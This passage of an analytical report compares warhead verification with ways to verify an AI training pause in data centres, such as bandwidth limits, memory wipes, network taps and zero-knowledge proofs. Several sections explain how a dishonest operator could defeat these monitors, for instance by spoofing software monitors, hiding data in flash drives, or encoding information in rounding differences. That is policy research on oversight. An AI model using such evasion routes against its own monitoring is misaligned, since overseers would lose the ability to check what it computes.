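| 202 | Californium, a neutron source | Neutrons | 4,485 | 28 |
| 201 | Empty container | Neutrons | 45 | 28 |
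| 205 | Depleted uranium | Gamma rays | 1,744 | 52 |
| 204 | Empty container | Gamma rays, in the range for plutonium | 130 above background | 146 above background |

The detectors easily found both sources, but they also raised a false alarm over one of the two empty containers and nearly raised one over the other. In bunker 201, neutrons were leaking in from the californium next door. After the organisers removed the sources, the count there fell from 45 to 1.5. In bunker 204, the inspectors had probably measured the background with the detector pointing in a different direction.

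Both problems arose because the inspectors could not have the containers moved and then measure the background where they had stood. A treaty could require hosts to move containers on request. Two empty containers are also far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Still, the problems occurred even though the team had prepared carefully and the host was not trying to deceive anyone.

A host could cheat by inflating the background measurement. If it hid a weak source nearby and raised the background from 13 counts to 100, the alarm threshold would rise from about 27 to 140. The host could then remove the source, and a container that gave 120 counts would pass. It could also surround a weapon with shielding. For the gamma-ray check, the inspectors tested for shielding by placing a known source behind the container and measuring how much of its radiation got through.

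Lepowsky and colleagues also warn that a state could store its weapons partly disassembled and keep the nuclear components where inspectors are not allowed to go. Inspectors might therefore need the right to check quite small boxes, which would give them many more objects to check on every visit.

### Warheads that nobody presents

Suppose a state owns 1,000 warheads, declares 900 and hides the other 100 in a bunker. It brings all 900 declared warheads to be dismantled. The reference is genuine, the equipment works perfectly and every warhead tested passes 20 rounds. The chance that any particular one is an undetected fake is below one in a million, but the tests provide no evidence against the existence of the hidden 100.

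A zero-knowledge protocol proves a claim about the item that the host presents. It cannot show that the host has no other items, because the inspector chooses at random only from the objects and detectors on offer. Similarly, a radiation check in a bunker covers only that bunker on that day. To conclude that a state has no warheads left, inspectors also need a complete declaration and a way to look for anything missing from it.

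Cryptography can partly help with the declaration. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that most published research is about inspecting individual warheads, and that exchanging information about whole stockpiles is not fully solved. It proposes that each state publish a short digital fingerprint of each warhead's secret record, called a commitment. As warheads moved, the state would add new commitments up to several times a day, along with zero-knowledge proofs that the secret records complied with the treaty's limits.

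Commitments would keep a state from rewriting its list after learning where inspectors planned to go. If inspectors found a warhead, they could ask the state to open the matching record, and a warhead without a record would be a violation. But someone would still have to find any warhead the state never listed, because it would have no commitment to check. Zero-knowledge proofs for AI computations have the same gap when an owner leaves chips off the declaration.

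## Showing that a running data centre did not train a model

A data centre that keeps answering users' questions during a training pause has no direct way to show that none of its activity was training. Proposals for inference-only verification, which means checking that such a site runs inference and does not train, therefore replace this negative claim with positive ones that a verifier can test. The owner might show that every answer leaving the building came from an approved model working on a recorded question, or that its racks exchanged too little data to have trained a large model together. If large-scale training would make such a claim false, evidence for the claim is also evidence that no such training took place.

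These methods cover only declared sites, so how effective they need to be depends roughly on how many chips are hidden elsewhere. Suppose a country has hidden 0.1 per cent of the world's chips, the low end of the AI Futures Project's range. If verification slowed secret training at declared sites by a factor of 1,000, all the world's declared chips together could do about as much secret training as the hidden ones. Slowing it further would achieve little, because the country could use its hidden chips instead. With 0.75 per cent hidden, the project's median, a factor of about 130 would be enough.

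### Snapshots of the weights

In Shavit's 2023 scheme, each chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, takes snapshots of the model's weights and saves a fingerprint of each. The owner must match these fingerprints to a training log. The inspector sees only a fingerprint of the log, and the two sides re-run parts of the training without exposing the log's contents. If a chip only serves an approved model, every snapshot should match that model's known weights. Unknown weights that change from one snapshot to the next would point to training.

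The scheme works only if the firmware can withstand government hackers. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use by 2023, many without the necessary security features. Shavit warned that it might be impossible to upgrade or even find them, and presented the scheme as a high-level design with several unsolved problems. Many newer proposals put the recorder on the network cables instead, so they work with old chips and neither side has to trust the chip's maker.

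### Limits on bandwidth

Large training runs usually spread copies of a model over many groups of chips. Each group calculates gradients from its own share of the data, and the groups then exchange gradients so that every copy makes the same change to its weights. During inference, each copy can handle requests without exchanging anything with the others. A cap on the traffic between groups should therefore slow training severely while barely affecting inference.

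Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a full set of gradients takes up 1.34 terabytes. If a training step lasts ten seconds and each group sends and receives a full set, its traffic is

2 × 1.34 × 10^12 / 10 ≈ 2.7 × 10^11 bytes a second.

For inference, they assumed a group of 72 chips, each handling 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At two bytes per token, the traffic is

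72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes a second.

They round these figures to 10^11 and 10^6, a ratio of 100,000. Both figures are rough, but a tenfold error would still leave plenty of room for a limit between them.

They also measured the traffic between two computers with two A100 chips each, running small models:

| Work | Traffic between the computers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes a second |
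| Training with rare exchanges | Bursts of 0.15 to 0.2 gigabytes a second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Answering in text | About 10 kilobytes a second |

A limit of 1 megabyte a second separated training from inference in every case. The training with rare exchanges used a published method in which the computers share updates once every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts still far exceeded the limit.

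The experiment used only four chips, and its monitor was ordinary software running on the computers under test. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this monitor "trivially spoofable", because a dishonest owner would control both the measurement and the report. They think it could still be useful as a voluntary measure within one country. Between rivals, the limit would have to be built into separate hardware that both sides could inspect. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has built a prototype that limits traffic with a separate network processor in each server tray.

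A strict bandwidth limit also slows some permitted work. At 1 megabyte a second, loading DeepSeek-R1 at one byte per weight would take nearly eight days. The verifier would have to allow exceptions, perhaps only for weights that a trusted server had checked against an approved list.

It is less clear how much a bandwidth limit would slow a determined developer. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need 28 hours to send one full set of gradients for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each. Published compression methods have worked for a model with 72 billion weights, and if they worked as well for a trillion, the slowdown might be only about tenfold, well short of 130-fold. Nobody has shown that they work at that scale, and a large data centre would have to coordinate far more copies of the model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also warn that limits may not stop reinforcement learning,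 which consists largely of inference, or methods that train only a small fraction of the weights. A limit would not affect a training run small enough to fit inside one group.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* adds two restrictions. Each group, or pod, would have just enough memory to run today's largest models, and a router would send users' requests to pods at random. Training takes much more memory than inference. Lucid Computing calculates that training a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times its estimate for a leading model today, would need at least 480 terabytes, while a pod has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory. It would have to span at least 36 pods, and the random routing would make it hard for them to pass intermediate results to each other.

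The company estimates that such a run would take at least 350 times as much computing time as normal. That would be enough if 0.75 per cent of chips were hidden, but not if only 0.1 per cent were. The 350 figure comes from an AI research tool, and the company has not yet built the system or had anyone try to break it. The estimate also assumes a cap of 1 gigabit a second per pod, and a cap ten times higher would reduce the figure to 35. The protection is weaker for models no larger than today's, which a pause would presumably also cover.

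### Wiping the memory

A rack behind a bandwidth limit can still train on its own for days and accumulate weight changes in its memory. Regular memory wipes would erase them. For each wipe, the rack fills its memory with data that it can produce only by using all the space. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows little time for the answers. If the owner had reserved part of the memory for something else, some answers would be missing or late. After the wipe, the rack reloads only approved weights and software.

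Wipes and limits strengthen each other, because only changes that have already left the rack can survive a wipe. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack can send 864 gigabytes a day, slightly less than a full set of changes to a trillion weights at one byte each. A daily wipe would therefore stop the rack from sending out a full set.

Current methods of provably wiping a rack are too slow to show that a running data centre did not train a model. In Amodo's first test, the wipe took about 24 hours and missed roughly 110 terabytes of spare capacity in the flash drives, which the computer can't normally reach. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 16 terabytes for a trillion weights, so the unwiped space could hold a saved training run of that size almost seven times over.

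Moving the drives out of the rack would remove this hiding place and might shorten the wipe to about 43 minutes. A daily wipe would then take up 3 per cent of the rack's time, which an operator might accept. Inspectors would still need to control what the racks could load from the relocated drives.

### Recording the traffic and repeating the work

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable, so a verifier can check what the data centre did instead of only restricting it. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how a check would proceed:

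1. Taps copy everything that enters or leaves a group of chips, including users' questions and the model's answers.
2. The taps turn the traffic into hashes, which are short digital fingerprints, and send only these to the verifier. The owner receives an identical copy and can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
3. The owner stores the original data, with a list of what each stretch of traffic contained.
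4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The owner brings the matching data to an isolated computing room at the site.
5. Computers in the room check the data against the hashes, run the declared model on the recorded question and compare the answer with the recorded one.
6. Each side has its own computer in the room, and the result leaves only if both computers agree.

The hashes commit the owner to the original data, so the owner can't change the data later undetected. If the data are missing or don't match the hash, the owner fails the check outright. If repeating the computation gives a different answer, the cause might be cheating, a wrong setting or a hardware fault.

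*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a site with 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day, based on failure rates from the training of Meta's Llama 3. Not every failure would spoil a record, but the two sides would need an agreed procedure for investigating mismatches. Without one, innocent faults could wreck the agreement, or a cheat could blame every mismatch on a fault.

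Random sampling keeps the number of repeated computations small. If 0.1 per cent of records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. For verifying a pause, it is more useful to know how many challenges would catch a training run of a given size. Suppose a site has 200,000 H100s, its records must account for all their computing time, and the verifier picks records in proportion to the computing they claim. A secret run of 10^24 FLOP in 30 days would take about 965 chips, or 0.48 per cent of the total. The owner would have to cover that time with false records, and about 620 challenges would have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If the owner spread the run over a year, it would take only 79 chips, and the verifier would need about 7,600 challenges, or 21 a day. An automated system could easily handle that many, but physically inspecting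 chips on this scale would take a large staff.

The calculation assumes that secret training always leaves a false record. If the owner could pass off busy chips as idle, there would be no false record to find. So the verifier also needs evidence of how hard the chips were working. Kimpson and colleagues showed that power meters are a poor source of this evidence.

An exact repeat also doesn't prove that the work was allowed, because an openly recorded training job would give the same result the second time too. The simplest solution is to approve a list of models and inference programs when the pause begins, and to require every recorded job to use only those. Without such a list, a verifier would have to judge unfamiliar programs and would find it much harder to separate training from inference, particularly if someone had written a program to mislead.

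### Why the repeat should be exact

Computers round off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A chip that serves many users at once may not always add in the same order, so repeating a request can give a slightly different answer. The verifier could accept small differences, but the owner could then use them to hide information in the answers.

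Cankaya and colleagues put the room for hidden information at about 0.1 bits per token. A site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak up to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 4 × 10^7 bits a second.

At that rate, a secretly trained 1-terabyte model could leave the building in under three days, even though every answer would pass the check. This worst case assumes full use of the site and complete control over the answers.

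Repeating the computation exactly would close this gap. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its researchers' conference papers reports that Cankaya has shown how to reproduce a model's outputs exactly if the owner records enough detail about the hardware and software it ran on. The verifier doesn't need identical hardware. DeepSeek has released software that makes its large model's calculations repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed. Exact repetition therefore looks feasible for ordinary inference. It will be harder for AI agents that search the web or run other programs, because the owner also has to record everything those searches and programs returned.

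### What a tap can miss

A tap at the edge of the site records only data entering or leaving it. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that this would not directly prevent secret training inside, but would only make it hard to get the results out. This is a serious limitation for a pause, because a government could train a model in secret and keep it in the building until the agreement ended. Taps between the racks could record the gradients exchanged during training.

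Taps inside a data centre would cost more than taps at its edge. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that edge taps would add less than 0.01 per cent to the cost of a data centre, and optical taps inside it about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. The verifier would probably have to sample the internal traffic at first, because there is too much to record in full. Many links within a rack are copper rather than optical fibre. Tapping those would require help from the companies that make the network equipment, and production could not start for at least a year.

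Every tap also needs a guarded perimeter, since a hidden radio or an extra cable could bypass the tap. Cankaya proposes continuous monitoring of the building by guards, cameras and sensors, with random inspections of the equipment inside.

The taps raise the same problem as the information barriers for warheads, because neither side trusts the other's electronics. Cankaya and colleagues handle this with passive optical splitters, pieces of fused glass that send the same light down two fibres. The verifier's device calculates the hashes, and the owner uses a splitter to see what the device sends out. The inspectors then have to examine a piece of glass instead of a chip with billions of transistors. Where the device needs random numbers, both sides commit to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two so that neither side can control the result.

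The parts of this gateway exist, and stock exchanges already use similar taps to record trades, but Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the whole device. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits, so a working version would need dedicated hardware or much faster software.

### Limits on each piece of work

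Recomputation would be less intrusive if the verifier didn't have to know which model had run. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a way to remove that requirement. It argues that inference naturally divides into small, separate pieces of work, but that training a frontier model can't be divided this way.

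The owner first commits to a fixed set of weights and software. All the site's traffic must then divide into pairs of inputs and outputs that meet three conditions:

- each input is below a set size;
- each output is below a set size;
- producing the output from the input and the fixed weights takes no more than a set amount of computing.

The verifier picks pairs at random, and the owner repeats the work within the limits. The owner could do this on its own computers, and the verifier would compare only hashes of the inputs and outputs. The weights would then never have to enter a machine the verifier controlled.

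A rough example shows why training should fail this test. A prompt of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes. A fairly small pretraining run today uses a trillion tokens, so reproducing the finished model from the fixed starting point would take about a million times as much input as the prompt, and a similar multiple of the computing. If the owner presented each training step as a separate piece of work, the input would have to include the weights and running averages from the step before, which are not part of the fixed starting point. For a very large model these might take up 10 to 20 terabytes, or 5 to 10 million times the size of the prompt. Compression could reduce the input, but the reduction would have to be enormous for training to pass the test.

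The paper argues that the protocols would catch frontier training even if someone designed a new training algorithm to get around them. That would be a big advantage over bandwidth limits, which depend on how engineers train models today. But the argument covers only frontier training, and a small fine-tuning job might need no more data or computing than a long answer. The protocols' limits on the size of each piece of work would also have to be high enough for legitimate uses. If AI agents spend days on a task and read millions of tokens, the verifier must allow larger pieces of work, and more training would fit inside them.

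These protocols still need taps that capture all the traffic and a way to stop the racks from saving partly finished training between pieces of work. Memory wipes could prevent this saving if they became fast enough.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof could let the owner show that an answer came from an approved model without repeating the work on a trusted computer or revealing the weights. The owner publishes a commitment to the weights. For a chosen answer, it then produces a proof that running those weights on the recorded question gives that answer. The verifier can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

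The usual objection is that these proofs take too long to produce. In one small test with tiny models, proving a single token took more than a million times as long as generating it. The proof hid the model's weights but not its design. At that rate, proving every token would be impractical, but a verifier could again check a random sample.

Suppose the site with 200,000 chips sets aside 0.1 per cent of its computing for proofs. If proving a token takes a million times as much computing as producing it, the site could prove one token in a billion. The site produces 4 × 10^8 tokens a second, so it would complete one proof every 2.5 seconds on average. If 0.1 per cent of its tokens were false, it would take about 3,000 proofs, or roughly two hours, to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a false one.

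That estimate may be too optimistic. Each new token depends on all the earlier text in the conversation, and some specialists think the proof would have to cover that text as well. With 10,000 earlier tokens, each proof could take 10,000 times as long, turning the two hours into more than two years. The owner might avoid this by committing to the model's intermediate results as they are produced, so that a proof has to cover only one step. Whether today's proofs are practical depends on how well this works, which nobody has yet tested at this scale.

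Sampling also leaves some room for cheating. If one token in a billion is checked with a proof, a cheating operator could produce about a billion false tokens before it could expect to be caught once. Those tokens would amount to a few gigabytes of data if the racks send out only text, but could be tens of terabytes if they also exchange intermediate results. Proof systems have also had programming errors that let people prove false statements, so a treaty would need heavily tested software.

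Researchers are working on methods that need less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) relies on statistical differences between the intermediate results of different computations. It also describes a version in which two servers do the same work and at least one is honest. *FlashProve-Next* (November 2026) aims to produce proofs for the answers of commercial chatbots while they run at normal speed, and to keep even the model's size secret.

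*FlashProve-Next* states that its proofs show that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not which chip performed it. That is enough for a customer who wants to know that the company used the advertised model. To verify a pause, the verifier also has to know what all the other chips were doing. Valid proofs for a billion answers would be no evidence against a training run elsewhere at the site, unless the verifier could also show that producing the answers had used nearly all the site's computing power.

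### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A pause that permits small training runs needs proof that those runs stayed small. Baker and colleagues estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the extra cost could be only 2 to 10 per cent.

Their method avoids proving the whole run. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the initial weights and a description of the procedure. During training, the chips save fingerprints of selected intermediate results at every step, and taps record fingerprints of the traffic between servers. The auditor later picks a step and some entries in its tables of numbers. The developer repeats that step on its own chips and supplies the values, and the proof covers only the chosen entries. With 4,605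 random entries, the chance of missing an error that affects 1 per cent of a table is

0.99^4605 ≈ 10^(−20).

Each proof can also include a running total of the computing used, which must stay below the permitted limit. To get around this limit, a developer might train on more data than it declared. If it used twice as much, half the steps would contain undeclared data, and seven random checks would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one such step. If it used only 10 per cent more, the same chance would require 49 checks.

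Peigné and colleagues estimate the cost of their protocol for a $100 million training run like that of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. The proofs would cost about $326,000, or 0.33 per cent of the budget. Most of the remaining cost would come from making the training exactly repeatable. When they measured this part on eight H100s with a model of 7 billion weights, training slowed by 1.6 per cent for short texts and 8.2 per cent for long ones. The other figures are estimates. Nobody has demonstrated a proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use. Peigné and colleagues call this proof the riskiest step in their plan, and say that failure could force them to redesign the protocol.

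One estimate is that a usable prototype would take about 36 months, or until the middle of 2029. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning, training across several sites, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Many leading models are of that type. Even a complete version would prove only that a declared run followed its declaration, so it would help enforce a size limit but add little to a ban on all training.

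### What exists and what is still a design

| Method | Evidence so far | Main thing left to test |
|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | Shavit's design | Firmware that a government cannot tamper with |
| Bandwidth limits | Traffic measured on four A100s, and Amodo's prototype limiter | A secure limiter at a large site, and the real slowdown of training |
| Memory wipes | Amodo's first test | A complete wipe in well under a day |
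| Taps and recomputation | Prototype taps from Amodo and another developer, Ulyssean, and exact repeats of inference | The secure gateway, and the full process from tap to result |
| Proofs of compartmentalization | A theoretical argument | Limits that suit a working data centre |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Proofs for small models | Affordable proofs for large models with long conversations |
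| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | The slowdown from repeatable training, measured on eight H100s | A proof of the backward pass |

Bandwidth limits are closest to practical use. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could install a software version in a few weeks, though a version that rivals could trust would take longer. For taps and recomputation, Cankaya and colleagues propose starting with one inference server, one gateway and one verification server. They expect a small team to build the gateway in a few months, with salaries making up most of the cost.

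## Where a training pause differs from a weapons ban

A treaty on warheads limits the dangerous weapons themselves, whereas a training pause limits the computation that changes a model's weights. Governments fear what the resulting models can do, and models could become more capable during a pause even if every method for checking a data centre worked perfectly.

### The edge of the banned act

Training is distinct in principle from running a model, because only training changes the weights. In reinforcement learning, however, updating the weights can be a small part of the computation.

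Suppose a developer has a model make ten attempts at each of many problems and then trains it only on the best attempt. If training on a piece of text takes three times as much computing as running it through the model, inference accounts for ten of every 13 units of computing, or 77 per cent. The developer could do the inference openly at a declared data centre, where it would pass recomputation because the answers really do come from the approved model. Only the remaining 23 per cent would have to run on hidden chips. This works best for a single round, because developers normally repeat the cycle with the updated model, which the declared site could not run without exposing the violation.

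Fine-tuning can be small enough to need no large site. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token, so fine-tuning a model of 50 billion weights on a billion tokens takes 3 × 10^20 FLOP. 16 H100s could do that in 13 hours. Under MIRI's draft agreement, both the chips and the run would be legal.

A model can also become more capable without further training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and more computing at that stage often improves the answer. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that on some benchmarks these models brought as large an improvement as the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all of today's language models. Some of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a form of training, so the comparison overstates the effect of extra computing at the answering stage alone. Still, *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) concludes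 that training compute is only a temporary stand-in for ability, and that a limit on it regulates a warning sign rather than ability itself.

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that if reaching a dangerous level of ability takes a great deal of inference, only large clusters could do it, and inspectors would already be monitoring those. This is reassuring only if the inspectors are looking for more than training. They would also need a limit on the computing used for any one task, like those in the compartmentalization protocols.

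The test ban's boundary is also unclear, which governments were able to accept partly because states learn much less from small tests than from large ones. Governments could accept an unclear boundary in a pause on large training runs for the same reason, as long as small runs stay much less useful.

### A limit that has to keep falling

The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium has stayed at 8 kg for decades. AI has no such constant, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. A fixed FLOP limit therefore permits more capable models every year.

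Estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given performance falls vary widely. Barnett, writing in August 2026, gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold a year. The low end comes from a 2024 study by Epoch AI researchers, which found that the compute needed halved about every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined scores from many benchmarks with the models' training compute and release dates. Its central estimate is sixfold a year, but its results range from no fall to fiftyfold. The sixtyfold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute and averages the trends with subjective weights. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6-fold a year when data quantity and model size are held constant.

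People often confuse the falling price of running AI models with the falling cost of training them. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of getting a given benchmark result from a model drops five- to tenfold a year, partly because of competition and cheaper hardware. Without those two effects, the fall is about threefold. This is close to the rate implied by Epoch's eight-month figure, but that figure describes training, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the apparent agreement between such figures hides quite different trends.

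If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, the time for it to fall tenfold is

1 / log10(r) years.

If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year (r = 3), it falls tenfold in 1/0.477, or 2.1 years. A limit that starts at 10^26 FLOP would have to drop to 10^25 FLOP by then to keep the achievable ability constant.

| Yearly fall | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | Equivalent limit after five years |
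|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 4.9 years | 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.3 × 10^17 |

The last figure is absurd because it implies that one H100 could finish such a run in about five minutes. The sixtyfold rate of decline therefore cannot last five years. That rate applies to the compute developers need to match abilities that somebody has already demonstrated, often with help from the stronger model's outputs. A secret project could catch up this way to the best models that existed when the pause began, but it would have no stronger model to learn from after that.

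There is also evidence that algorithmic efficiency would improve more slowly during a pause. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 study estimated for 2012 to 2023. Their small-scale experiments and a survey of other work could explain a gain of less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest seems to come from two changes that bring greater benefits in larger runs: the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data. Developers' computing budgets grew about fourfold a year over that period, so larger runs may explain much of what looks like steady progress from new ideas. If so, a pause that kept runs small would also hold back efficiency, and a small hidden project would gain less than the historical trend suggests.

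Negotiators could also begin with a lower limit. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, starting at 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26 adds 4.2 years before permitted training runs can reach that capability. A treaty could specify a yearly reduction in the limit, but the parties would have to agree on a rate, and expert estimates range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. Each reduction makes inspection harder. If inspectors can safely miss 8,000 H100s when the pause begins, then with a threefold yearly reduction they can safely miss only 800 about two years later.

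### Weights have no material balance

Nuclear accounting works because removing 8 kg of plutonium from a store leaves 8 kg less in it, which a good enough measurement would show. Copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so inspecting the original would not reveal that a copy had been made.

Suppose inspectors take a fingerprint of the weights at a declared data centre on the first day of a pause and find the same fingerprint every month for a year. They would know that nobody changed those files, but someone could have trained a copy on hidden chips in another building during that year.

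Ordinary training also produces many copies of a model's weights. As Barnett points out, developers train with many instances of the weights on different chips and save checkpoints, and the best openly available models take up only about 1 terabyte. Even tamper-proof logs might miss a copy, because an attacker can sometimes recover weights from a chip's physical emissions. This is easier for a developer inside the building than for a foreign spy. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. South Africa could dismantle its six bombs and let inspectors account for the uranium, but a government caught with a forbidden model cannot prove to a rival that it has given the model up.

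At the outset, a training pause does not require inspectors to count copies of existing models, because those models stay legal. Inspectors count chips instead, which a state cannot copy as it can a model. If a state violates the pause and finishes training a new model, containing that model would mean policing very small groups of chips, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. Catching the training run before it ends takes much less effort.

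### How early is early enough

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes the IAEA's main task as the timely detection of significant quantities of diverted material. The agency defines "timely" by how long a state would need to turn each material into parts for a bomb. Its goal is to detect diversion within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside used fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

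A training run has no fixed length, since more chips finish it sooner. Inspectors aiming to detect a run within one month would catch a run of 10^26 FLOP in progress only if the hidden stock were smaller than about 96,000 H100-equivalents, which is 0.05 per cent of the chips in the AI Futures Project's 2029 scenario. With the project's median hidden stock of 1.5 million, the run would take two days.

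A state that diverts plutonium still has work to do a month later, whereas a model can be copied almost as soon as training ends. Daley writes that a regime "provides information, not a warning" if it detects the training only after the model has been copied.

Inspectors can get earlier warning by watching the preparations. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months. Finke therefore suggests that a country should give four months' notice before leaving an agreement, so the others have time to respond.

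Construction time does not delay a violator whose chips are already in place. A government that expelled the inspectors from a declared site with 200,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in two weeks. But the expulsion would alert its rival at once, whereas training at a hidden site would not, and the rival could restart its own training the same day.

### Gan's clock

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to examine whether such a restart would come in time. In the model, two countries pause, with one six months behind the other. Both keep installing chips, so their computing doubles every six months. Extra computing has diminishing returns in research, so research capacity doubles only every 12 months.

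If the follower secretly resumes training, it advances through its own research and by absorbing what the leader already knows. Absorption closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month and at first supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress. Its contribution shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months rather than six to catch up.

The reason the time shrinks is easiest to see in a simpler case that Gan also works out, where the follower has as much computing as the leader and learns nothing from it. The follower has to repeat the leader's last six months of research. Because capacity doubles yearly, that work amounts to 1 − 2^(−6/12), or 0.293 units. If the follower starts d months into the pause, its capacity has grown by a factor of 2^(d/12), and it catches up in

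T = 12 × log2(1 + 0.293 × 2^(−d/12)) months.

This gives 4.4 months at the start of the pause, 2.4 after one year and 1.2 after two. In the main example, where the follower is weaker, the time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Both countries' best models stay the same throughout, so the visible gap between them is a poor guide to how long either side has to react.

A fixed deadline for detection therefore goes out of date. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to detect cheating within a year, which is about right on the first day. The follower starts a secret run in month 12, and inspectors catch it ten months later. They have met the deadline, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they caught it.

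The 2015 nuclear deal restricted Iran's centrifuges as well as its uranium, so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb. After the deal broke down, Iran installed more and better centrifuges and enriched more uranium, and American officials came to estimate that it would need only weeks. The counterpart for AI would be a cap on new chips. Gan's window shrinks because computing keeps growing, so an agreement that froze the stock of chips would keep that window from shrinking.

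To put a date on the danger, Gan adds a game. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race, and a country that breaks out without an answer gets 3.2. Monitoring produces m true findings a month on average, so the chance of catching a breakout within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that is caught ends up in a race. Cheating does not pay if

(1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 + e^(−mw) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

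which means that mw must be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by complying instead of racing, so m can be at most 0.0556. The window must then be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that in month 18.9, and from then on effective monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

The direction of this result is sturdier than the date. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost as illustrations and writes that the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. They move a long way when the inputs change:

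| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing as the leader | Never holds |

Cooperation can hold even when inspectors would probably miss a cheat. At the minimum level of monitoring, they catch one 32 per cent of the time, which is enough to make cheating not worth the risk under these payoffs. To catch 90 per cent within the first 12 months, m would have to be 0.19, about three and a half times the level either country would accept.

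The model also leaves out false alarms, and it assumes that overtaking a paused rival, even briefly, decides the contest. In Gan's own simulation, a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause still reaches the most advanced level first. A government that cared only about who reached that level first would have much less to fear from a secret run than the example suggests.

### Research that needs few chips

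A cap on training leaves people free to invent better ways to train. Finke notes that such a cap would not pause AI even if it were set below today's usual run sizes, because data and algorithms would keep improving. Barnett expects governments would have to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

That would make a pause more like the ban on biological weapons, which has the weakest verification of the three main weapons bans. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has no standing inspectorate. As Daley explains, a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the building around it may be full of legitimate trade secrets. Negotiators worked on an inspection protocol from 1995 until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. They had disagreed over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls, and Daley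 thinks the nature of the technology made those disagreements harder to settle.

The Soviet Union showed how much a state could hide under the Biological Weapons Convention. It helped bring the treaty into force, then expanded its weapons programme inside a network of seemingly civilian institutes with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat. Western agencies suspected the programme but learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

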